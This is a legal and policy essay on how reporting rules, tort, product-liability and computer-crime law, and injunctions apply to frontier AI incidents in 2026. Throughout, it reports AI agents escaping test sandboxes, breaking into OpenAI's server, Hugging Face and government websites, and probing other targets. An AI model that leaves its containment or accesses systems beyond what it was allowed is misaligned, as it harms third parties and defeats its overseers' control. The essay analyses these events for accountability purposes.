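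*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by GovAI's Zaheed Kara, proposes filling this gap by making near misses reportable, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they reported early and candidly. Without such protection, a company that reported a near miss might be providing evidence for lawsuits against it.

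A legislature could make a broad reporting trigger tolerable by requiring less from developers when they report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer might at first send only a brief notice, and provide details once it had dealt with the incident or if officials asked. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, and companies could sometimes combine and anonymise them. The narrow definitions in today's laws would then apply only to more burdensome duties. California's current definition is narrow, yet a report of an incident that meets it need only give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

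This arrangement seems better than searching for one perfect definition. An overly broad definition is acceptable if a doubtful case only requires a one-page form, but not if it leads to an order to shut down a model. The developer would still need to investigate properly. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report begins with a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly.

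Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to have the power to revise the list of reportable events, since some kinds will become well understood and new ones will appear. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only which models and developers fall under the law, not the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in July. The department can also only recommend changes. Someone who shares Ball's fear of agencies that expand their own powers might object to giving an agency more discretion. But a power limited to reporting would be less dangerous than a power to license models, because an overzealous official could at worst demand too many reports.

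*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The law's incident definition has done badly by that standard so far. The study calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to plan how officials will sort the reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of the reports it receives. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

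The federal government has meanwhile made a much broader demand with much less legal backing. After the visa applications came to light in October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer. It then put an official in charge of designing a way to report them. No federal statute clearly requires such reports, so a developer that disagreed about what counted as an incident would have no definition to consult.

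California may act sooner than Congress. In November a panel Newsom had convened recommended wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, as Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports. The shorter deadline would not have helped in July, because the company had no duty to report.

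## How liability law treats a harm nobody was sure would happen

California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the July attack, but their decision does not prevent lawsuits over it. Hugging Face had not sued by late August and had instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide who pays when an AI agent attacks a third party, so lawyers mostly have to predict the answer from older cases.

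Suppose a Californian developer is testing how well its newest agent can hack, and the agent gets onto the internet and breaks into a company that books appointments for clinics. The booking company spends $400,000 on investigators and repairs and loses $1 million in sales while its service is down. One patient misses an urgent treatment and suffers a permanent injury that costs her $2.6 million. Nobody at the developer wanted this to happen or was sure beforehand that it could.

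### Negligence

Both victims would probably sue for negligence, and the patient has the stronger claim. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, even without a contract between them. The duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss is much narrower. The booking company could argue that the agent damaged its property by corrupting its files, but a judge might well refuse to make the developer pay for the lost sales.

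Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap a "remedial black hole". In one example, a developer carelessly builds an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human salesman would be liable for fraud, but the agent is not a legal person, and the developer had no duty to protect the customer from financial loss, so the customer cannot recover the money from anyone. Ramakrishnan wants judges to fill the gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Hacking is a crime, so this duty could help the booking company, although a judge would have to extend it to an agent that escaped before its release.

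The victims must next show that the developer was careless. After the July attack, Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argued that OpenAI's decision to switch off safety filters and run the models in a poorly contained environment "begins to look like a failure to exercise reasonable care". A developer does have to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do, but this makes the quality of the containment more important. Courts also treat a failure to follow the industry's own safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

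Most of the evidence will be in the developer's logs. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, without an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. A more aggressive version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. He expects most victims could find enough evidence without either rule, but that the cost of finding it would lead them to settle for less or not to sue.

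Finally, the victims must show that the carelessness caused their losses. This is fairly easy for the booking company if it knows whose agent attacked it, but it may never find out. The patient has to prove a longer chain of events, and the developer could blame the booking company's weak security or the clinic's failure to call her.

### How much a developer must foresee

The developer's best defence is probably that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Whether that is true depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm. Almost anyone could have predicted that an agent built to hack might hack someone if it escaped, even though nobody could have predicted that this agent would find a particular flaw and use it to attack a particular booking company.

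Courts usually require only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, but they have disagreed about how broadly to define that kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, so it did not matter that nobody expected an explosion. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), someone knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted and burned a worker. The English Court of Appeal rejected the worker's claim because it considered a splash foreseeable but not an eruption.

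On the approach in *Hughes*, the developer would have trouble calling the intrusion unforeseeable, because the developer was testing the agent's ability to break into computers. That defence would have been more plausible for the OpenAI agent that got into the Australian health-statistics website in June, because its task was to look up public spending on medicine. The developer could also argue that even if the intrusion was foreseeable, a missed treatment was not. That argument seems weak, because hackers have disrupted hospitals for years.

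Judges could define foreseeability so broadly that it excludes nothing. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses the view that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when individual failures are not. Yao accepts that this view helps establish that a developer owes some duty, but points out that it does not help a court divide blame between developer and user.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that developers should not benefit from the unpredictability of their own products. It contends that AI systems are opaque because developers put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making models that people could interpret and predict. It therefore argues that courts should relax the foreseeability standard where it usually defeats plaintiffs. The article considers duty the most urgent place for reform. A judge normally decides whether a duty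 exists, and can end the case before a jury hears it if there is none. The article would have judges recognise duties for whole categories of cases, without examining the detailed facts of each case. Foreseeability would still limit liability when the court considered whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

Its premise is only partly right, because nobody knows how to build an equally capable model whose behaviour is easy to predict. Often the only real alternatives are to build a weaker model or test the strong one more cautiously. But the developer did have those alternatives, and the patient had no say in the decision. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the booking company.

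According to The Indian Express, the law professor Ryan Calo worries that there could be "victims without perpetrators" because foreseeability and intent are hard to prove. His worry applies less to the booking company, because someone designed the test and decided how to contain it. It is more serious for the first victim of behaviour that no developer had seen in any test.

### How knowledge of a risk raises liability

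In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the chance of harm without it, and L is the loss. Judges rarely do the arithmetic, but it shows why a developer's knowledge matters. The two victims lost $4 million between them. Suppose that the developer could have prevented this by spending $100,000 to run the test on machines with no network connection. If a reasonable developer would have put the chance of an escape at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss was only $4,000 and skipping the precaution was not careless. If an earlier agent had already reached the internet from the same test, and the chance was now 1 in 10, the expected loss was $400,000 and skipping it was careless.

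The two cases involve the same test, agent and harm, and differ only in the evidence the developer had beforehand. A risk can therefore become known in law before anyone is hurt, without a legislature having to define a dangerous capability. Liability law is usually associated with demonstrated harm, but it also considers evidence about capabilities, though normally only after the harm has happened.

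OpenAI had a lot of such evidence when it resumed testing on 7 July, because agents had already breached its software server in May and June. OpenAI could answer that it had rebuilt the server and that the agents then found new flaws. A plaintiff would reply that after two breaches OpenAI should have expected a third. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI employees had also raised concerns about security during tests and that the company ignored them.

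Van der Merwe and colleagues expected AI companies' public acknowledgements of risk to help make serious misuse foreseeable in court, and the same reasoning should apply to escapes. The blogger seldo points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that OpenAI had said that something like the July attack could happen. But a general statement that AI may be dangerous is much weaker evidence than a security alert about the same server, because a company can say that it was talking about future models. Since OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, every other developer has had notice that agents can escape from hacking tests.

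Ramakrishnan fears that liability discourages developers from looking for risks. Courts partly deal with this by asking what a reasonable developer should have known, but proving what a test would have shown is harder than producing the results of a test that was run. Ramakrishnan therefore wants officials or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating risks properly.

Keeping records can also protect a careful developer. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, advise companies to document the risks they considered before removing a safeguard, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They think a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. The analysis will probably help less if it identified a serious danger and the company went ahead anyway.

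### Strict liability

Porcaro would avoid most of these arguments by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous, or abnormally dangerous, activity, which would make the developer strictly liable. A jury would then not need to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care was.

Van der Merwe and colleagues list the main factors that courts consider: how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Very few companies train frontier models, which favours the plaintiffs, but the models' value favours the developer. Porcaro relies mostly on how little reasonable care can do. He argues that safeguards are bound to be imperfect because the models are complex, unpredictable and changing quickly, so some danger to other people's computers will remain.

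One difficulty with strict liability is that a better sandbox would have stopped many of the agents that escaped in 2026. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a company that had shipped a toxic chemical through the Chicago area, because it thought that carelessness had caused the leak and that negligence law could deal with carelessness. An AI developer could make the same argument, though it would be awkward to insist that more care would have prevented the attack.

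Porcaro also admits that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm, so it fits the patient's case better than the booking company's. Uncertainty would still matter, because a judge would have to decide whether frontier AI is dangerous enough to qualify. Before July 2026, a plaintiff's evidence of that danger would have been mainly staged tests and expert warnings. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are generally reluctant to extend the doctrine to new activities.

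Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, with the changes he proposes, partly because AI models produce benefits their developers can't charge for. Suppose that a model for finding software flaws would be worth $10 million to the public, that the developer would earn $2 million of this, and that the model would cause an average of $3 million in harm even if the developer took all reasonable care. Society would gain a net $7 million. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for the harm and would lose $1 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence a careful developer would owe nothing, so it would release it.

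In that example, however, the victims bear $3 million in losses so that other people can benefit. A supporter of strict liability could reply that the government should subsidise useful models if it wants more of them. The example also leaves in place Gabriel Weil's objection that a company can often defeat a negligence claim by following established practice.

Ramakrishnan's other reason is that negligence is broad enough to cover almost anything a developer does, including using a model internally, protecting its weights poorly and publishing them. This is probably the better argument for an escape during a test. The argument about public benefits is weaker there because a developer can often isolate a test more thoroughly and still learn most of what it would have learned.

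### Whether a model is a product

Under product liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but this applies only if the model counts as a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a teenager had used before his suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question.

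The plaintiffs would also have to show a defect. If an agent broke into a stranger's computers, they would probably argue that its design was defective. Some American courts ask whether a product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. That test favours the plaintiffs, since consumers don't expect a program to attack a clinic's booking service. Other courts ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. Under that test, an expert would have to show that different training would have kept the agent within its limits, which may be impossible if nobody knows why it exceeded them.

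Proving a clear defect would probably not help these victims, because the developer never sold the agent. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability covers products that companies sell or distribute commercially, which leaves out internal use, stolen weights and many free releases of weights. The same model may already be on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in July, but the copies that did the damage were running inside the company with some safeguards off. Product liability therefore offers little remedy for harm caused by tests, although tests produced most of the serious intrusions of 2026.

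### Computer-crime law

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would in principle suit the booking company best. A victim with losses of at least $5,000 can sue under it, and those losses can include repairs and revenue lost while service was interrupted. But the company would have to prove that the developer intentionally accessed its computers without permission.

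Cohen and colleagues suggest relying on a part of the act that covers reckless damage. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could be reckless. This seems to stretch the law, because the provision still requires intentional access, even though the damage need only be reckless.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI and how its case differed from the Morris worm. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. He did not mean to cause the damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. The cases differ because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI apparently meant its agents to stay in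 a sandbox. A developer that knew its agents were breaking into other companies and let them continue would be in a position much closer to Morris's.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors may therefore bring more of these cases, but an executive order cannot change what they have to prove.

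A federal appeals court considered AI agents under the same act in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), decided on 4 August. Perplexity makes a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for the user. The agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the website. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, then sued, and a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop.

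The appeals court cancelled that order. It held that the agent was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the agent could not break the law. It also held that, on the facts before it, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Since the act is mainly a criminal statute, the judges resolved any ambiguity against liability. They also worried that Amazon's reading might make ordinary shoppers accomplices.

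The court decided little else. It did not say whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or whether a company with more control over an agent might count as the one accessing a website. It also did not decide whether Perplexity had permission or whether Amazon's losses qualified, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains. The ruling concerned a temporary order, and the case continues in the lower court. On 10 September the appeals court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

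The ruling would be of limited help to a developer whose agent escaped from a test. Perplexity could point to a customer who had asked the agent to shop, but the developer was running the test itself, and its own computers communicated with the booking company's. That makes it easier to argue that the developer accessed the booking company's computers than that Perplexity accessed Amazon's. Intent would remain the main obstacle to liability. At the hearing in June, a judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" (Stockopedia), and the court's opinion did not answer the question.

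British law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence only if the person knows it is unauthorised. Another offence in the act covers recklessness and includes "causing an act to be done", which might describe running an agent. But HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) argues that this offence would not seem to apply to someone who did not know the agent would act against another company's computers. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether carelessly or recklessly releasing a system that can do such damage should be a crime.

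Slabe proposes an offence that would not require proof of intent. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company's AI system had caused harm above a set threshold, including during internal use. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He based the proposal on a British offence under which a large organisation can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by its staff. Prosecutors would still have to wait for harm to occur, and a low threshold could make companies criminally liable for fairly minor intrusions.

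### California's ban on blaming the AI

The developer might argue that the agent acted on its own and that no person caused the intrusion. California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026, when AB 316 took effect. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

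The law restricts defendants less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote it, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly to blame. The patient would therefore still have to prove duty, carelessness, causation and injury.

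AB 316 bars a developer from arguing "the agent did it, so we are not responsible", but still allows it to argue "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do it". In practice, the two arguments may be hard to separate, because much of the evidence for them would be the same. The law mainly prevents a judge from treating an agent like an independent criminal whose decision frees everyone else from liability. It does not help a victim who struggles to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

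### The European directives

The European Commission proposed two laws on this subject in 2022. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims sue for negligence by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The intrusions of 2026 have revived the argument, partly because they happened during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left.

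Members of the Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Italy has already introduced its own rules, which since 30 September have let people harmed by AI systems seek disclosure of evidence, rely on a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and claim directly against liability insurers (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*).

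The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Under the original text, coverage would have started a day later, but the EU corrected the date in May (Official Journal of the European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). Models already on the market before 9 December remain under the 1985 directive.

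Each member state has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect. By June only about a third had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland still had not published one, though its government expected to meet the deadline. If a country is late, victims there could struggle to rely on the new rules, because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

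The directive makes clear that software, including software that runs in the cloud, is a product. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a victim must prove a defect and a link between the defect and the damage, but not fault. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. They can also order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume the product was defective if the company refuses.

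If the victims were in Europe, the patient could claim under the directive but the booking company could not, because only natural persons may do so. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not change the practice that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes at JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes them.

Even the patient's claim might fail, because the developer had not placed the agent on the market. She could argue that the developer had put it into service by using it commercially inside the company. But "put into service" means first use within the EU, so this argument would not help her if the test took place in California.

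A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is often called the development-risks defence, the closest thing in European law to a rule about harms nobody was sure would happen. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the manufacturer or its industry actually knew. A published test from an independent laboratory could therefore defeat the defence even if the developer had never read it.

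The defence also becomes harder to use over time. Under the new directive, the defect must have remained undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer controlled the product, and Matheson notes that a manufacturer keeps control while it can still supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can nearly always update it. After the intrusions of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered that agents sometimes go beyond their limits. It might still argue that this agent's particular defect was undiscoverable, so European courts may also have to decide how specifically to define the defect. Member states can exclude the defence for certain kinds of product under strict conditions.

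Britain may follow. On 8 October its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, but does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Who pays when several companies are involved

A developer that tests its own model is also its evaluator and user, so it has few others to blame. Legal experts told The New York Times that such cases may be among the clearer ones for liability.

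Anthropic and Meta could blame Irregular, the outside evaluator that supplied their test environments, for the intrusions by their models, and Irregular could blame them. AB 316 expressly allows such arguments. Suppose a California court awarded the booking company its repair costs and the patient her $2.6 million, for a total of $3 million in economic losses. Suppose it also found the evaluator 70% at fault and the developer 30%. The victims could collect the whole sum from either the evaluator or the developer. If the evaluator had only $500,000, the developer would end up paying $2.5 million instead of its $900,000 share. A contract between the two could divide the cost differently, but it would not bind the victims.

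Once a customer deploys an agent, a court has to ask what the customer authorised. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to contact people but not to spend that much. Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from the task. The further it went from what the customer had approved, the more responsibility would shift to the developer.

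Porcaro would let victims recover their full damages from either the user or the company hosting the model, which would spare them this argument. In Europe, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable as if it had made the agent, according to ActuIA. A company also counts as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market.

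The publisher of open weights is the hardest to hold liable. American courts usually don't hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. The European directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable for it. A negligence claim is still possible if the publisher should have foreseen the danger, but the publisher can blame whoever removed the safeguards or connected the model to the internet. If that person was a hobbyist testing an agent at home, the patient might win her case and still collect almost nothing.

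## Whether a court can stop development before harm

In 2026, nine state attorneys general and several non-profits asked American courts for injunctions against AI developers, and some wanted work on the most advanced models to stop altogether. Nobody had reported a ruling on any of these requests by early December. Earlier plaintiffs with similar fears have mostly lost, usually because they could not show that the harm was likely or that it would fall on them in particular.

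### What a plaintiff has to show

A plaintiff who wants a temporary injunction, which lasts until the trial, usually has to show a federal court that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm (harm that money can't make up for later) without the order, that their hardship without the order would outweigh the defendant's hardship under it, and that the order would serve the public interest. A plaintiff who can't show all four doesn't get the injunction, according to a federal court order in Docket Alarm, a database of court filings.

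Probable harm is the hardest requirement to meet when the plaintiff fears a disaster that has never happened. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar because it might injure whales. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely. Judges also generally want the harm to be imminent, so they may find a request premature if the plaintiff thinks a model will escape at some point in the next 20 years.

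The judge Richard Posner wrote the trade-off as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant the injunction if

P × H > (1 − P) × D

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, H is the harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the order, and D is the harm to the defendant if the court grants it. Suppose the plaintiffs have a 20% chance of winning and a pause until trial would cost the developers $50 billion. The right-hand side is then $40 billion, so H has to be more than $200 billion. If the feared catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, anything over a 2% chance of it happening before the trial would be enough.

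Posner's formula would therefore let a judge stop development because of an unlikely disaster, provided the disaster was big enough. The rule in *Winter* would not, because it requires harm to be likely however large the loss, and a 2% chance is not a likelihood. This protects developers from invented catastrophes, but it also makes it hard to get an injunction against the unlikely but very large harms that worry advocates of early action.

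State courts, where the plaintiffs filed all the 2026 suits, use similar tests but can be more flexible. California judges consider both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. When a state sues to enforce a statute, judges often presume that violating it harms the public.

A private plaintiff who wins a temporary order usually has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves mistaken, and no charity could post a bond of $50 billion. State governments are usually exempt. A permanent injunction requires no bond but comes only after a trial, which a judge can sometimes schedule early. In its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit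 company but offered Elon Musk an early trial.

### Claims that do not need an injury first

Courts have long been willing to stop a public nuisance before it injures anyone if the danger is serious enough. In the late 1970s, a company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Wilsonville, Illinois. The village feared that the ground would sink and let the chemicals out. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, because it thought a substantial injury was highly probable. One judge wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is devastating. Plaintiffs trying to stop AI development would need a court to accept an argument close to this one, which was not part of the Illinois court's ruling.

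Judges disagree about whether nuisance law covers products. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not think nuisance law applied to making and selling lawful products. In 2017, however, a California appeals court held paint companies liable under nuisance law for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

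California's Unfair Competition Law may be more useful to the plaintiffs. It forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a judge may issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in one. "Unlawful" covers violations of almost any other law, so a company that breaks a hacking statute or creates a nuisance may also violate this one. "Unfair" can cover practices that no other law forbids, although California's courts have never agreed on a single definition. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under this law, but that matters little if they mainly want the company to stop.

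### Who may sue

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means that the defendant has injured them or is about to, and that a court order would probably help. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, failed on both points when he asked a federal judge to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted better safety measures. Hunt wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he turned to the courts because he did not trust the president or Congress with the decision.

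The judge in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) dismissed Hunt's complaint. A threatened injury has to be "certainly impending", but Hunt had written that jobs "could" disappear and that AI systems "may" misuse Hawaiian culture. He had also not shown that the harms would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii, and his expertise in AI safety did not make him more than a bystander. An order against OpenAI would also have left its competitors free to offer similar systems in the state. The judge quoted an earlier California ruling in which the court told other plaintiffs worried about humanity's future that they were in a court, "not a town hall meeting". She let Hunt amend most of his claims, and he asked for an injunction again that October.

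These limits come from the federal Constitution and do not bind state courts, which is probably one reason the 2026 plaintiffs sued in state court under state law. Suing is even easier for an attorney general, because a state can bring a case to protect the public without having been injured itself.

A private group that sues under California's Unfair Competition Law must still have lost money or property. The state's supreme court made this easier to show in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy, and the court held that diverting staff time could count as a loss if the work served the group's existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. The next year, the US Supreme Court took a stricter view of federal standing, ruling that a group cannot create standing by spending money to oppose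 a defendant's actions.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance. Most of it concerns harm the state says ChatGPT has already done, such as advising mass shooters, encouraging suicide and addicting children. In one paragraph, the state also alleges that OpenAI released its product although Altman and the company believed it might cause human extinction. Florida asked for penalties, damages, and orders about children's data and misleading claims of safety, but it did not ask the court to halt development.

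The case moved to a federal court, which sent it back to the state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier filed a motion asking for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* reports. He also asked the judge to bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

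*Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the motion cited earlier intrusions, namely the attack on Hugging Face and cases in which OpenAI's systems had got into government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge.

A temporary injunction is supposed to protect the plaintiff until the court decides the claims in the complaint. Florida's complaint is about what a chatbot does to its users, and a trial over whether OpenAI misled parents would not settle whether it may train another model. This mismatch weakens the motion regardless of whether the forecasts are right, though Florida could try to fix it by amending the complaint.

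OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A voluntary pause does not usually end a lawsuit, because the company can resume at any time, but it makes the danger look less imminent. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

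### The suit over the attack on Hugging Face

The day after Florida's motion, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, had waited to see whether Hugging Face would sue. He went ahead after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

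Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the legal theory. LASST says that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law and that this was also unfair competition. The computer-crime law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. It says it was injured because its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. That fits the ruling in the Aetna case fairly well, though OpenAI could reply that explaining AI accidents to regulators is part of such a group's normal work.

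The suit depends less on prediction than the others, because LASST has to show only that something that has already happened is likely to happen again. Its complaint cites later disclosures that OpenAI's agents had probed other targets. LASST asks for an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It does not seek damages. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST also wants changes to development practices it considers unsafe.

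The word "knowingly" could defeat the purpose of the first order. OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after they had been shut out, so it could argue that the attack would not have breached such an injunction. LASST's answer is that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026). The evidence from May and June supports this for OpenAI's own software server, but it does not show that anyone at the company knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

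OpenAI called the attack "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### The eight states

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states claim that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance. Like Florida's lawsuit, theirs begin with users whom the chatbot allegedly coached to harm themselves or others. They also accuse the company of creating agents that hack, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

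They mostly ask for conventional remedies, including civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young people. But Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want a ban on developing models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

That request would be hard for a court to grant as worded. An injunction has to be specific enough for the defendant to know what it forbids, because a company that disobeys can be punished for contempt of court. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about what those values are. It is also unclear what counts as a model improving itself. OpenAI's models already help with much of its research, so the injunction might stop most of the company's work or none of it, depending on how broadly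 the court defines self-improvement.

The suits were still recent enough in early December that *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) introduced them to other lawyers.

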